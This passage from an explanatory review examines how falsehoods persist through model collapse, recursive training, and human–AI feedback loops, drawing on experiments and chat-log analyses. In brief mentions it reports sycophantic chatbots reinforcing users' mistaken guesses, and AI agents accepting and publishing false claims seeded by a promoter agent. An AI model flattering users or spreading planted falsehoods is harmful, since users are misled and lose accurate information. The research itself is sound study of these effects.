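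Correcting a model's answer doesn't always remove the effects of the false training either. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and retrained them on the true ones until they preferred the correct capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. A simple program then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick each country's capital from eight cities. The program was right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. It was right 88.4% of the time with models that had received the same extra training but had never learned the false capitals.

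These models had originally seen false statements in place of the true ones. When the model had seen both, it was right 82.7% of the time after the correction. The second case is more like that of a popular myth, and its result is much more encouraging, although both results come from a few runs of one small model.

### A rare phrase and a popular myth

A handful of copies was enough for a model to learn "vegetative electron microscopy" because few other documents contained the words around the scanning error, and before 2022 apparently none explained that the phrase was a mistake. Similarly, a few pages can fill a data void.

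By contrast, the corpus contains many rebuttals of the 10% myth, such as "It is a myth that people use only 10% of their brains". Training on this sentence could strengthen a model's link between brains and 10%, because the sentence contains the myth, but it also makes "myth" a probable word whenever the claim is discussed. Although none of the experiments above trained models on a mixture of claims and explicit rebuttals, models can evidently learn both sides, since Koopman and Zuccon got them to argue each.

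A model can therefore learn the more frequent claim, the more coherent one and the fact that people disagree, and produce whichever best fits the preceding text. An extreme example is the model that used a false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it when looking for errors.

This may also help explain why chatbots reject brain myths when asked about them directly but go along with them in practical requests. Rebuttals mostly appear where people discuss whether a claim is true, and a lesson plan for "visual learners" rarely includes one. Among lesson plans, the learning-styles myth may be contradicted almost as rarely as "vegetative electron microscopy" was in the old scans, however many articles refute it elsewhere.

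## Model collapse: what happens when models train on model output

"Vegetative electron microscopy" persisted because several developers trained models on the same old pages. A falsehood could also persist, or spread, because later models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Researchers simulate this by training a model, having it write a new corpus, training another model on that corpus, and so on. The models often lose variety and accuracy as this repeats, an effect called model collapse.

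### The experiment that made model collapse famous

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. This cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

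The researchers then fed the articles to the model in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it predicted the next 64 after each block. These predictions formed a new corpus the same size as the original, which the researchers used to train the next model. The process ran for nine generations. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original, perplexity rose only slightly.

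Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later models often repeated phrases like this, but discouraging repetition didn't help and doubled the perplexity.

Shumailov and colleagues had the models search for highly probable continuations, which favours typical text. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, drew words at random instead, using the same model and articles. Perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations, so the search method can't fully explain model collapse.

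### Why rare content disappears first

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned it perfectly writes 10,000 new ones. A fact found in only one of the original documents has a 37% chance of appearing in none of the new ones. For a fact found in ten documents, the chance is about 0.005%. The next model, trained on the new documents, can't learn a fact that is missing from them, so the loss is permanent unless someone adds outside text.

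Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus.

Le tested the same idea on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After twelve generations of training only on earlier output, the corpus kept a fifth of its rare words (those outside the thousand most common). Replacing 10% of each corpus with fresh passages from the book raised that share to 49%, and replacing half raised it to 86%. A calculation based only on word counts predicted these results to within three percentage points, so chance in sampling explains almost all of the loss in this model.

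Popular falsehoods are common by definition, so sampling is unlikely to remove them from the corpus. It is much more likely to remove a little-known refutation, such as the single Turkish page that refuted a conspiracy theory in Mike Caulfield's example. Sampling could therefore leave a falsehood in the corpus and remove the only text that contradicts it.

### Keeping the old text

Shumailov and colleagues' harsher condition discards all earlier text after each generation, but most old web pages stay online when new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old text with adding to it. They trained small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. They then trained the next model from scratch on either the new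 stories alone or all the stories so far.

When new stories replaced old ones, the models' error on test stories rose with every generation, but when the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. The larger size of the accumulated collection explains only part of this difference, because models trained on equally large collections made up entirely of machine-written replacements still got worse, although more slowly.

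Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear models, which are far simpler than language models. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error added by generation *i* is proportional to 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

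A model can have a low average error and still lose particular details. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people, but the models seemed to stop producing glasses. The children's stories are also an odd stand-in for human text, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

Researchers still debate how much human text a corpus needs. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* presents a proof that mixing in a steadily shrinking share of real data eventually fails. *When Models Don't Collapse* presents a proof that collapse is avoidable even as the real share shrinks to nothing. The second proof assumes that the original data stay in the corpus. It also needs certain statistical assumptions, without which collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly.

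A model trained only on machine-written text can avoid collapse. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), collapse depends on whether the text comes, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model can safely learn from another model that is anchored to reliable data.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of nearly all variety, the loss of rare content and the appearance of invented content.

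In one experiment with an image model, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely because developers don't delete real text between generations, and they are using more data and filtering it better. In the simplest mathematical model of collapse, the time until only one kind of output remains grows with the amount of data. They calculate that with as much text as the public web holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse. But they expect models to lose some rare content, and they don't know how much or how fast.

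Their paper reappeared at a 2026 machine learning conference as *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, a position paper at the same conference, is more pessimistic and argues that collapse threatens communities with few resources. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because rare content is easiest to lose in a language with little text.

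None of the eight definitions of model collapse covers the persistence of a popular falsehood. Most tests of collapse compare a model's output with human text, which contains the falsehood, so a model that repeated the myth that people use only 10% of their brains exactly as often as people do would pass them.

### Does factual accuracy fall?

More recent experiments have measured whether models get facts right, as well as how varied or predictable their text is. There is good reason to expect mistakes to grow from one model to the next. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that a model can't delete a word it has already written. After one wrong word, it continues in a way that fits the mistake, which can produce a coherent but false story. The next model then learns the whole story.

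Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, trained successive generations of Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages were machine-written. They tested each generation on questions about geography, history, religion and general facts. Accuracy fell in all three conditions, fastest when all the text was machine-written. With 25% or 50% machine-written passages, the models kept giving fluent, confident answers as they became less accurate.

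One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, was what the Spanish wanted in America. The original model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. In the 25% condition, the sixth generation chose escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936, and later generations gave the same wrong answer. The familiar story of English settlers may have displaced a less familiar one, though one question isn't enough evidence to establish that. When all the text was machine-written, the model was producing nonsense by the fourth generation, so a reader would at least notice that something was wrong.

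Keisha and colleagues didn't compare their results with a model trained repeatedly on human text alone, so some of the decline could come from repeated training on short passages that had little to do with the questions. A further test makes this more likely. When the training passages were about religion, accuracy on the religion questions fell by only 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.8 points for general passages, even though the share of machine-written text was the same.

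In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained two small models to answer medical research questions from a supplied passage. They compared training each generation on its predecessor's answers with training every generation on the original human answers.

After three rounds of training on model answers, the share of medical terms in the larger model's answers that also appeared in the supplied passage fell by 24 percentage points. With human answers, it rose by 9 points, so repeated training alone can't explain the fall. The average answer also grew from 42 words to 60 when the models trained on each other's answers. A term missing from the passage isn't necessarily wrong, so the experiment measures accuracy only indirectly.

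Le invented the facts to measure accuracy directly. Each of 2,000 fictional people lived in one of 50 cities, and the training text mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. OPT-125m couldn't have known any of these facts beforehand. Le ran ten generations with different shares of fresh text. The fresh text always stated the current facts, and the previous model generated the rest of the training text. In some runs every generation started again from the original OPT-125m, and in others it continued from its predecessor.

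| Share of fresh text | Correct, restarting each time | Correct, continuing from predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |
| 100% | 55% | |

Among models that restarted, those with 30% fresh text had only about a third of the knowledge of those with entirely fresh text. Models that continued from their predecessors did much better because they kept what earlier generations had learned, but they also kept outdated facts. When 40% of people moved to another city between generations, models with 30% fresh text gave a former city for 21% of people if they continued and 8% if they restarted. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3%.

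It isn't obvious which design is closer to practice. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, no leading developer had built each model from its predecessor. But *Layer of Truth* says developers increasingly update existing models by training them on new text, and warns that repeated falsehoods in that text could gradually displace well-established facts.

All three experiments used far smaller models and far less text than commercial chatbots do, but they show that accuracy can fall while the writing stays fluent. They provide less evidence about whether models come to share the same falsehood. Le, for example, counted correct and outdated answers but didn't check whether successive models settled on the same wrong city.

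### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of the documents on a subject support a popular falsehood and 40% correct it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how repeated training on model output could affect the falsehood. The example leaves out post-training and assumes that people's beliefs don't change in response to what models write.

In the first case, a model reproduces these shares exactly and writes a new corpus to replace the old one. The expected share of documents supporting the falsehood stays at 60% in every generation. Chance moves the actual share up or down a little each time, and if this goes on long enough, one side will disappear. The falsehood has a 60% chance of taking over completely, because the final share is either 0% or 100% and its expected value is still 60%. Shumailov and colleagues state the general rule.

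The average therefore does not reliably predict what happens in any one sequence of models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) makes the same argument about collapse in general. But the takeover is very slow unless there are few documents, so plain resampling is a threat almost exclusively in data voids. By the standard formula for this kind of random drift, the takeover would take about 13,000 generations on average with 10,000 documents, and about 13 with ten.

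If the old documents stay and each generation adds an equal number, chance matters even less. Starting from 100 documents, chance would typically move the share by about 4 percentage points in total, no matter how many generations follow, and neither side would disappear.

A model can also exaggerate the majority view. Let *x* be the share of documents that support the falsehood, and suppose that their share of the model's output is:

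*x*² ÷ (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

This rule squares a falsehood's odds in each generation. A falsehood that starts at 60% has odds of 3 to 2, which become 9 to 4, or 69%. In the next generation they become 81 to 16, or 84%, and the one after that reaches 96%. A falsehood that starts at 40% falls to 31%, then 16%, then 4%, and dies out.

The rule has a counterpart in chatbots, a setting called temperature that controls how randomly they choose words. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses words as often as its probabilities imply. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which for a single choice between two words gives exactly this formula. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with replaced data, error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

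Selecting text can have a similar effect. When Le kept only the half of each model's output that the model rated most probable, 5% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% when Le chose the half at random. Training may also exaggerate majorities. Krestnikov's models favoured whichever rule was more common, though Krestnikov compared probabilities rather than counting what the models wrote.

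Fresh human text limits the exaggeration. If half of each corpus is new human writing in which the falsehood still has a 60% share, the next share is:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × *x*² ÷ (*x*² + (1 − *x*)²)

The share settles at 75%, because the model turns 75% into 90%, and the average of 60% and 90% is 75%. If only 24% of the corpus is machine-written, roughly the largest recent estimate for the whole web, the share settles at about 64%.

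| What the next model learns from | Start | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact resampling, old text replaced (expected share) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% or 100% |
| Exaggerated output only | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| Exaggerated output only | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Exaggerated output added to all earlier text | 60% | 65% | 69% | 72% | approaches 100% |
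| Half exaggerated output, half fresh human text | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| 24% exaggerated output, 76% fresh human text | 60% | 62% | 63% | 63% | 64% |

Keeping the old text protects against random losses, but the fourth row shows that the falsehood still becomes more common if each model leans towards the majority and no new human text arrives. It does so slowly, reaching 86% after ten generations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no increase in error when data accumulated, even at the low temperature. The calculation may therefore be too pessimistic, but their measure averages over every word in the test stories and would barely change if the models shifted on one claim.

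Post-training could change these results more than any of the rules in the table. Suppose a developer has taught a model to reject the falsehood, so only 10% of the model's output supports it. If half of the next corpus is this output and the other half is human text, 60% of which supports the falsehood, the overall share falls to 35%. But post-training can also reinforce mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) is about models that learn false statements from their own sampled answers, including statements made on the way to a correct final answer.

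### When the correction is the majority view

The exaggerating model amplifies whichever claim dominates the corpus, true or false. For a famous myth, the dominant claim may be the correction. If 70% of the pages about the 10% myth reject it, one generation of exaggerated output raises that share to 84%, and the next raises it to 97%. Repeated training on model output would then help eliminate the myth from what models write, even if no one checked the facts.

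When scientists overturn a claim that almost everyone believes, most existing text still supports the claim, so a model that leans towards the majority view will keep repeating it. In one of Le's simulations, 5% of facts changed in each generation. Models that always stated the majority view needed 32% fresh text to be right 70% of the time, while models that stated each view as often as it appeared in their corpus needed 12%.

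The majority view can also differ between kinds of text. Suppose that 80% of articles about the learning-styles myth reject it, while 90% of lesson plans assume it is true. One round of exaggeration would raise these shares to 94% and 99%. Chatbots would then reject the myth more often when asked about it directly, but also assume it more often when asked for practical help such as a lesson plan. An average over all the pages could hide both changes.

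## Tests of the whole loop: laboratory experiments and ChatGPT logs

The worked example of repeated training assumed that people's beliefs stay the same whatever the models write. A few studies have tried to include people in the loop. Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a system on slightly biased human judgements and then had other people use it (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*).

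### Sad faces

Fifty people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces in each set were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

Glickman and Sharot used these 5,000 answers to train a neural network of a type common in image recognition. When it judged new sets of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time, a bias of 15 percentage points, up from 3 in the answers it was trained on.

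The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Only 63% were correct, and when a picture gives few clues to what a person will say, the best guess is whatever people say most often. Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers trained the network on correct answers, with 3% switched to create a bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time.

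Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. They did so in 33% of the cases where the two answers differed. They also learned the network's bias and applied it to new faces before seeing its answer. Their initial answers were "more sad" 51% of the time in the first block of trials and 61% in the last, with an average of 56%.

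An original bias of 3.1 points therefore led to a rise of 6.4 points in the next group, which would be a loop gain of about 2. The network multiplied the bias by five, and people adopted about two-fifths of the result. If every turn of the loop worked like this, the bias would grow until it reached the limits of the scale.

Nobody knows whether it would, because the experiment stopped after one turn and the last group's answers never went back into the network. The figure of 2 also assumes that all of the network's bias came from the human bias. Noise alone might have biased the network in one direction, so the right comparison would be a network trained on equally inconsistent answers with no overall bias.

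### Replacing the network with people

To test whether people would amplify the bias without AI, Glickman and Sharot ran a version in which people replaced the network. Fifty people saw the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then saw this second group's answers. They changed their minds in only 11% of disagreements, and their own judgements hardly changed.

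The network was more biased than the people it replaced, and participants also knew it was an AI. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers ran two more versions, falsely labeling the network as a person in one and the people as an AI in the other. The table shows how many percentage points the share of "more sad" answers rose in each case.

| Where the answers came from | Described as an AI | Described as a person |
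|---|---|---|
| Neural network | +6.4 | +3.9 |
| People | +2.5 | +0.9 |

People learned more from the network even when they thought it was a person, probably because its bias was larger and more consistent. The AI label added to the effect as the trials went on. The small figure in the bottom right corner doesn't show that people resist a biased person, because the people in that version were only slightly biased.

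### From faces to facts

Judging a blurred impression of 12 faces is very different from holding a belief about the brain. Participants couldn't look up the answer, remember having learned it or ask the network for its reasons. They had no earlier opinion to defend, and the slight bias they started with disappeared with practice. Someone who hears that people use only 10% of their brains may already know a refutation, or can search for one. Participants also saw the network's answers 300 times in one session, while few people ask a chatbot about the same myth more than once. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasted.

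The closest parallel may be with myths that underlie a chatbot's answers. A teacher who receives many lesson plans for "visual learners" could pick up the assumption and apply it to new lessons, much as participants applied the network's bias to new faces. The teacher might not notice this influence, either. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the share of dots moving to the right, with help from three simple programs. One program overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and people's own estimates rose by about 2 points. They thought an accurate program had influenced them more, although the two programs' measured influence was the same.

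The accurate program improved people's judgement, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The same link can therefore carry corrections.

A third experiment tested something closer to a factual belief. Glickman and Sharot used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. In the United States, about 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, briefly viewed some of the pictures, and then chose again. The share who picked a White man rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it went from 28% to 27%. The experiment tested only the model's effect on people, because Stable Diffusion had not been trained on participants' answers.

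The network's fivefold exaggeration may not carry over to language models either. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained language models on their own output and tracked traits such as sycophancy. The traits usually stayed the same or faded, and rarely grew.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A loop could also strengthen a false belief if people and language models treat each other's opinions as if they were new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, describes this with a mathematical model that can run for any number of turns.

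In the model, one language model and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number, such as the temperature of a lake. In every round, each takes a thermometer reading that is right on average but contains some random error. The people tell the language model their current estimates and how sure they are. The language model combines these with its own readings and reports the result to everyone.

Each person then adds this report to their own readings as though it were independent, even though it already includes what that person said earlier. The language model makes the same mistake with the people's estimates, which include its own previous report.

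The language model multiplies the weight of each person's evidence by λ₁, and people multiply the weight of the language model's evidence by λ₂. These two numbers represent how much each trusts the other. At a value of 1, the other's evidence counts at full weight, and at 0.1 it counts at a tenth of that.

To see what happens, follow a single reading. The person who took it gives it a weight of 1, and the language model gives it a weight of λ₁. When the language model reports back, each of the N − 1 people gives the same reading an additional weight of λ₁ × λ₂. Added up over all of them, the reading has come back with a weight of:

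R = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

R is like the loop gain, but it measures the weight of evidence rather than belief. Each further trip multiplies the returning weight by R, so after *n* trips the reading's total weight among the people is 1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ.

| R | Weight after 1 trip | After 10 trips | After 50 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 |

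When R is below 1, the weight levels off. People count all but the newest readings about equally often, which makes them too confident but doesn't distort the average. Their estimate approaches the true temperature as readings accumulate.

When R is above 1, a reading's weight grows exponentially with its age. New readings can't arrive fast enough to balance the first ones, so random errors in the first few rounds never average out. People also become increasingly certain of the result. This is called lock-in, and it means that contrary evidence no longer changes a belief.

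The change comes at (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, which is the value for 100 users with trust of 0.1 each way. At that value, a reading's weight grows only in proportion to its age, and the estimate still reaches the truth, though people become far too sure of it on the way. Any more trust causes lock-in. Qiu and colleagues also ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values, and the estimates moved towards the truth when the product was 0.9 or 1 but settled on a wrong value in every run when it was 1.1.

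### How false is a locked-in belief?

Qiu and colleagues conclude that this process locks in "false beliefs", but their theorem uses a very strict standard. It proves that, above the threshold, the final estimate has zero probability of being exactly right. An estimate that is wrong by a thousandth of a degree counts as false. (As printed, the theorem refers to each person's private average, which always approaches the truth. The proof concerns the combined estimate.)

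The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, but the weights above make it possible to calculate one. Suppose that there are 100 people and that a single reading is typically wrong by 1 degree:

| Trust each way | R | Typical final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 1.1 | 0.02 degrees |
| 0.141 | 2 | 0.05 degrees |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1–0.3 degrees |

Just above the threshold, the group ends up about as accurate as if it had properly averaged 2,500 readings and then stopped learning. That is accurate enough for most purposes. Even with complete trust, the final estimate is more accurate than one person's single reading. Many popular falsehoods are also yes-or-no claims, and a small error in weighing the evidence would usually still leave people with the right answer.

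The errors are small because they are independent and largely cancel out between people, but shared errors don't cancel. Suppose that for the first ten rounds everyone uses a thermometer that reads 5 degrees too high, then switches to an accurate one. With R at 1.1, those ten rounds permanently keep about 38% of the weight, and the estimate stays 1.9 degrees too high. If R were below 1, the error would fade as accurate readings came in.

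A popular falsehood is much more like the faulty thermometer, because many people hold the same mistaken belief before the loop begins. The model therefore explains how such a belief could survive good evidence better than it explains how the belief would arise. But the theorem assumes independent errors throughout, so it doesn't directly cover a shared error.

### Is there enough trust for lock-in?

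With 100 million users, trust of one in 10,000 each way would bring R to the threshold of 1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people give each individual less weight as a group grows, and language models may do the same. If a model gives all its users together the weight of one person, (N − 1) × λ₁ equals 1 and R equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the model more than their own evidence, however many users there are.

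A private loop between one person and a chatbot has a similar limit, because R is then λ₁ × λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if at least one of them gives the other's view more weight than its own. Sycophancy might have that effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that people tend to look for examples that fit their current guess, then fail to account for having seen only such examples. A chatbot can produce new ones on demand, so examples based on the user's guess look like evidence for it.

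People could protect themselves from a chatbot's errors by trusting it less, but only if they find out that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares people who received feedback after each conversation with an assistant to people who received none. Those who received feedback came to rely on helpful and unhelpful assistants to different degrees, while the others showed no systematic change in reliance. Someone who asks a chatbot about a brain myth rarely gets any feedback on the answer.

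There is better evidence that language models count the same evidence twice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small models yes-or-no questions and reports from various sources. They stated in the prompts which reports contained a new observation and which only repeated an earlier one. After ordinary training on the task, eight repeats still shifted the models' confidence by about as much as a move from 50% to 73%. Extra training on matched examples reduced this shift by about 90%. Huang and colleagues also tested a loop in which a more confident model received more repeats, but they used a formula in place of people.

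The lock-in model also leaves out many forces that could keep a real loop from escalating. People check facts and talk to one another, and language models learn from textbooks and experiments as well as from users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge these forces but leave open how they would interact with the loop.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next replaced the thermometer readings with opinions in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum. The same model played an expert, who saw the group's opinions and gave each person advice. The questions included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring.

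The simulated people started with varied views on each of the four topics. After up to 200 rounds, they had gathered near one end of the 0-to-1 scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On population decline, some switched from one side to the other.

This shows that opinions can converge when an adviser repeats a group's own views back to it, but the instructions contributed a lot to this result. They told the simulated people that the expert knew the subject and that they were keen to update their views. They also required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. The expert had to choose one of the existing opinions instead of combining them. An opinion the expert never chooses will tend to disappear, much as rare facts disappear when models train on samples of earlier output.

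All four topics are also largely matters of opinion, so the simulation can't show whether a group would converge on a factual error. A test with a known answer could have given some of the simulated people good evidence in each round and measured whether the others accepted it.

It is also doubtful that language models accurately simulate how people change their minds. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models' positions changed more often than the participants' did, but by smaller amounts, and the models did not reliably predict which comments people would find convincing. They did better when they started from each person's real opinion. The lock-in simulation also started from real opinions, but from the second round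 onwards it used opinions the model had written, so small differences from human behaviour could build up over 200 rounds.

### Did ChatGPT users become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and various versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The users reached the models through a website that mirrored ChatGPT, over about a year.

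Beliefs are hard to read from chat logs, so the researchers measured the variety of concepts in users' messages. They had a language model list each conversation's concepts, such as "climate change", and a program arranged 5.4 million of them into a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. They then picked random pairs of concepts and found the smallest branch that contained both. If that branch is usually large, the concepts are only loosely related and the messages are varied. The main analysis left out 97,809 conversations that looked automated and used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

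If a loop was narrowing people's ideas, variety should have fallen over time. For political and moral concepts, it fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. When the researchers included every concept, variety fell for both models. They suggest that users may have moved certain kinds of task from one model to the other, although this wouldn't easily explain the difference for political and moral concepts.

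The researchers also expected variety to fall faster whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, which OpenAI would have trained on more recent human text. Slow changes, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, can't easily explain a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches in the data. Other measures of variety mostly showed the same result for two of the switches. For the third, several showed no significant change, and one showed a weak change in the opposite direction.

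Another analysis followed the heaviest users individually, to check that the bends weren't caused by a change in who was using ChatGPT. On all six measures, new versions appeared to reduce variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result on the main measure, based on 181 users, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops happened. Even if the new versions caused them, that would show only that models influence what users write. A new version could narrow conversations because its answers were shorter or more cautious, even if it had learned nothing from the previous version's users. To show a loop, the researchers would need to know what each version had learned from people influenced by an earlier one.

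The analysis of the logs also doesn't measure whether users' beliefs are true. If 60% of users believed the 10% myth and 40% rejected it, variety would fall whether everyone came to accept it or reject it. The measure doesn't even distinguish believers from those who reject the myth, because messages asserting it and messages refuting it contain the same concepts.

### "Delve" in podcasts

There is stronger evidence that chatbots change what large numbers of people say, though it concerns their choice of words rather than their beliefs. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines words that ChatGPT uses more than people do, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". The researchers studied speech because a "delve" in an article may have been pasted from ChatGPT. A revised version covers podcasts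 published up to April 2026. The researchers kept only unscripted conversations, which came to 737,083 hours from 824,634 episodes.

The researchers estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common than this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, though the change was clear for only 15. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, they found no such rise.

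An experiment with 496 people suggests how this happens. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

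People seem to hesitate before posting claims that might damage their reputation, but using a word carries no such risk, and speakers don't have to decide whether it is true. The podcast results therefore can't be used to estimate how easily a myth would spread. They are more relevant to assumptions that people repeat without thinking of them as claims, such as the one behind the phrase "visual learner".

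The later history of "delve" also shows that a loop can reverse. Its use peaked in mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample from all subjects. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models had also almost stopped adding it when they edited text. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed more common than before.

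Researchers have often treated new human text in training data as an outside source that keeps models from drifting. Yakura and colleagues conclude that this source is no longer fully independent if people have absorbed some of their language from models, even when nobody has pasted in a chatbot's answer.

### Loops with false claims

Some experiments from 2026 use factual claims but have no people in the loop. One is Liu's test of recirculated articles, described earlier, in which the effect depended on the claim. When articles about a NASA briefing returned to the models that wrote them, the number that gave the wrong city without rejecting it rose from six of eight to eight of eight, while the number that endorsed it fell from two to none. For a false quotation, recirculation made the error less common.

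In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built networks of six AI agents that could exchange messages, keep memories, search a simulated web and publish articles on it. One agent in each network promoted a false claim, and the other five judged it for themselves. The 540 claims concerned things that don't exist, such as invented products. When the researchers asked the models about the claims directly, no model accepted more than 9% of them. After ten rounds in a network, average acceptance ranged from 35% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.5 at 50%.

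An agent that accepted a claim published an article supporting it, which other agents could then find, completing a retrieval loop. When the promoter went silent halfway through, acceptance stayed high in the two models tested, changing by less than one percentage point. But it also stayed high when Yu and colleagues stopped the five ordinary agents from publishing, so the promoter's articles, together with messages and memories, were evidently enough to mislead the agents without a feedback loop. This was possible because nothing on the simulated web had mentioned the invented things beforehand, which left a data void for the promoter to fill.

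In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), language models passed texts from one to the next 100 times, and people then read either the original or the final version. Readers found the final versions more polished and credible, although the factual content had deteriorated. A claim that has circulated among models may therefore be more persuasive when it reaches people. But nothing the readers thought or wrote went back to a model.

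No published experiment appears to have run the whole loop on a factual claim with human participants. Qiu and colleagues suggest that chatbot companies could randomly assign users to different versions and follow them over time. They also suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that changes a chatbot's answers for some volunteers and not for others. Either experiment would test only part of the loop unless someone also trained a model on what each group later wrote.

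## Ways to interrupt the loop

The evidence on most remedies concerns a single link of the loop. Modest remedies can still have a large combined effect, because the loop's gain is the product of the links' sensitivities. Suppose the gain is 0.5, so that a film that directly raises belief in the 10% myth by 10 points ends up raising it by 20. If one remedy halves the sensitivity of the first link and another halves that of the third, the gain falls to 0.125 and the total increase falls to 11.4 points.

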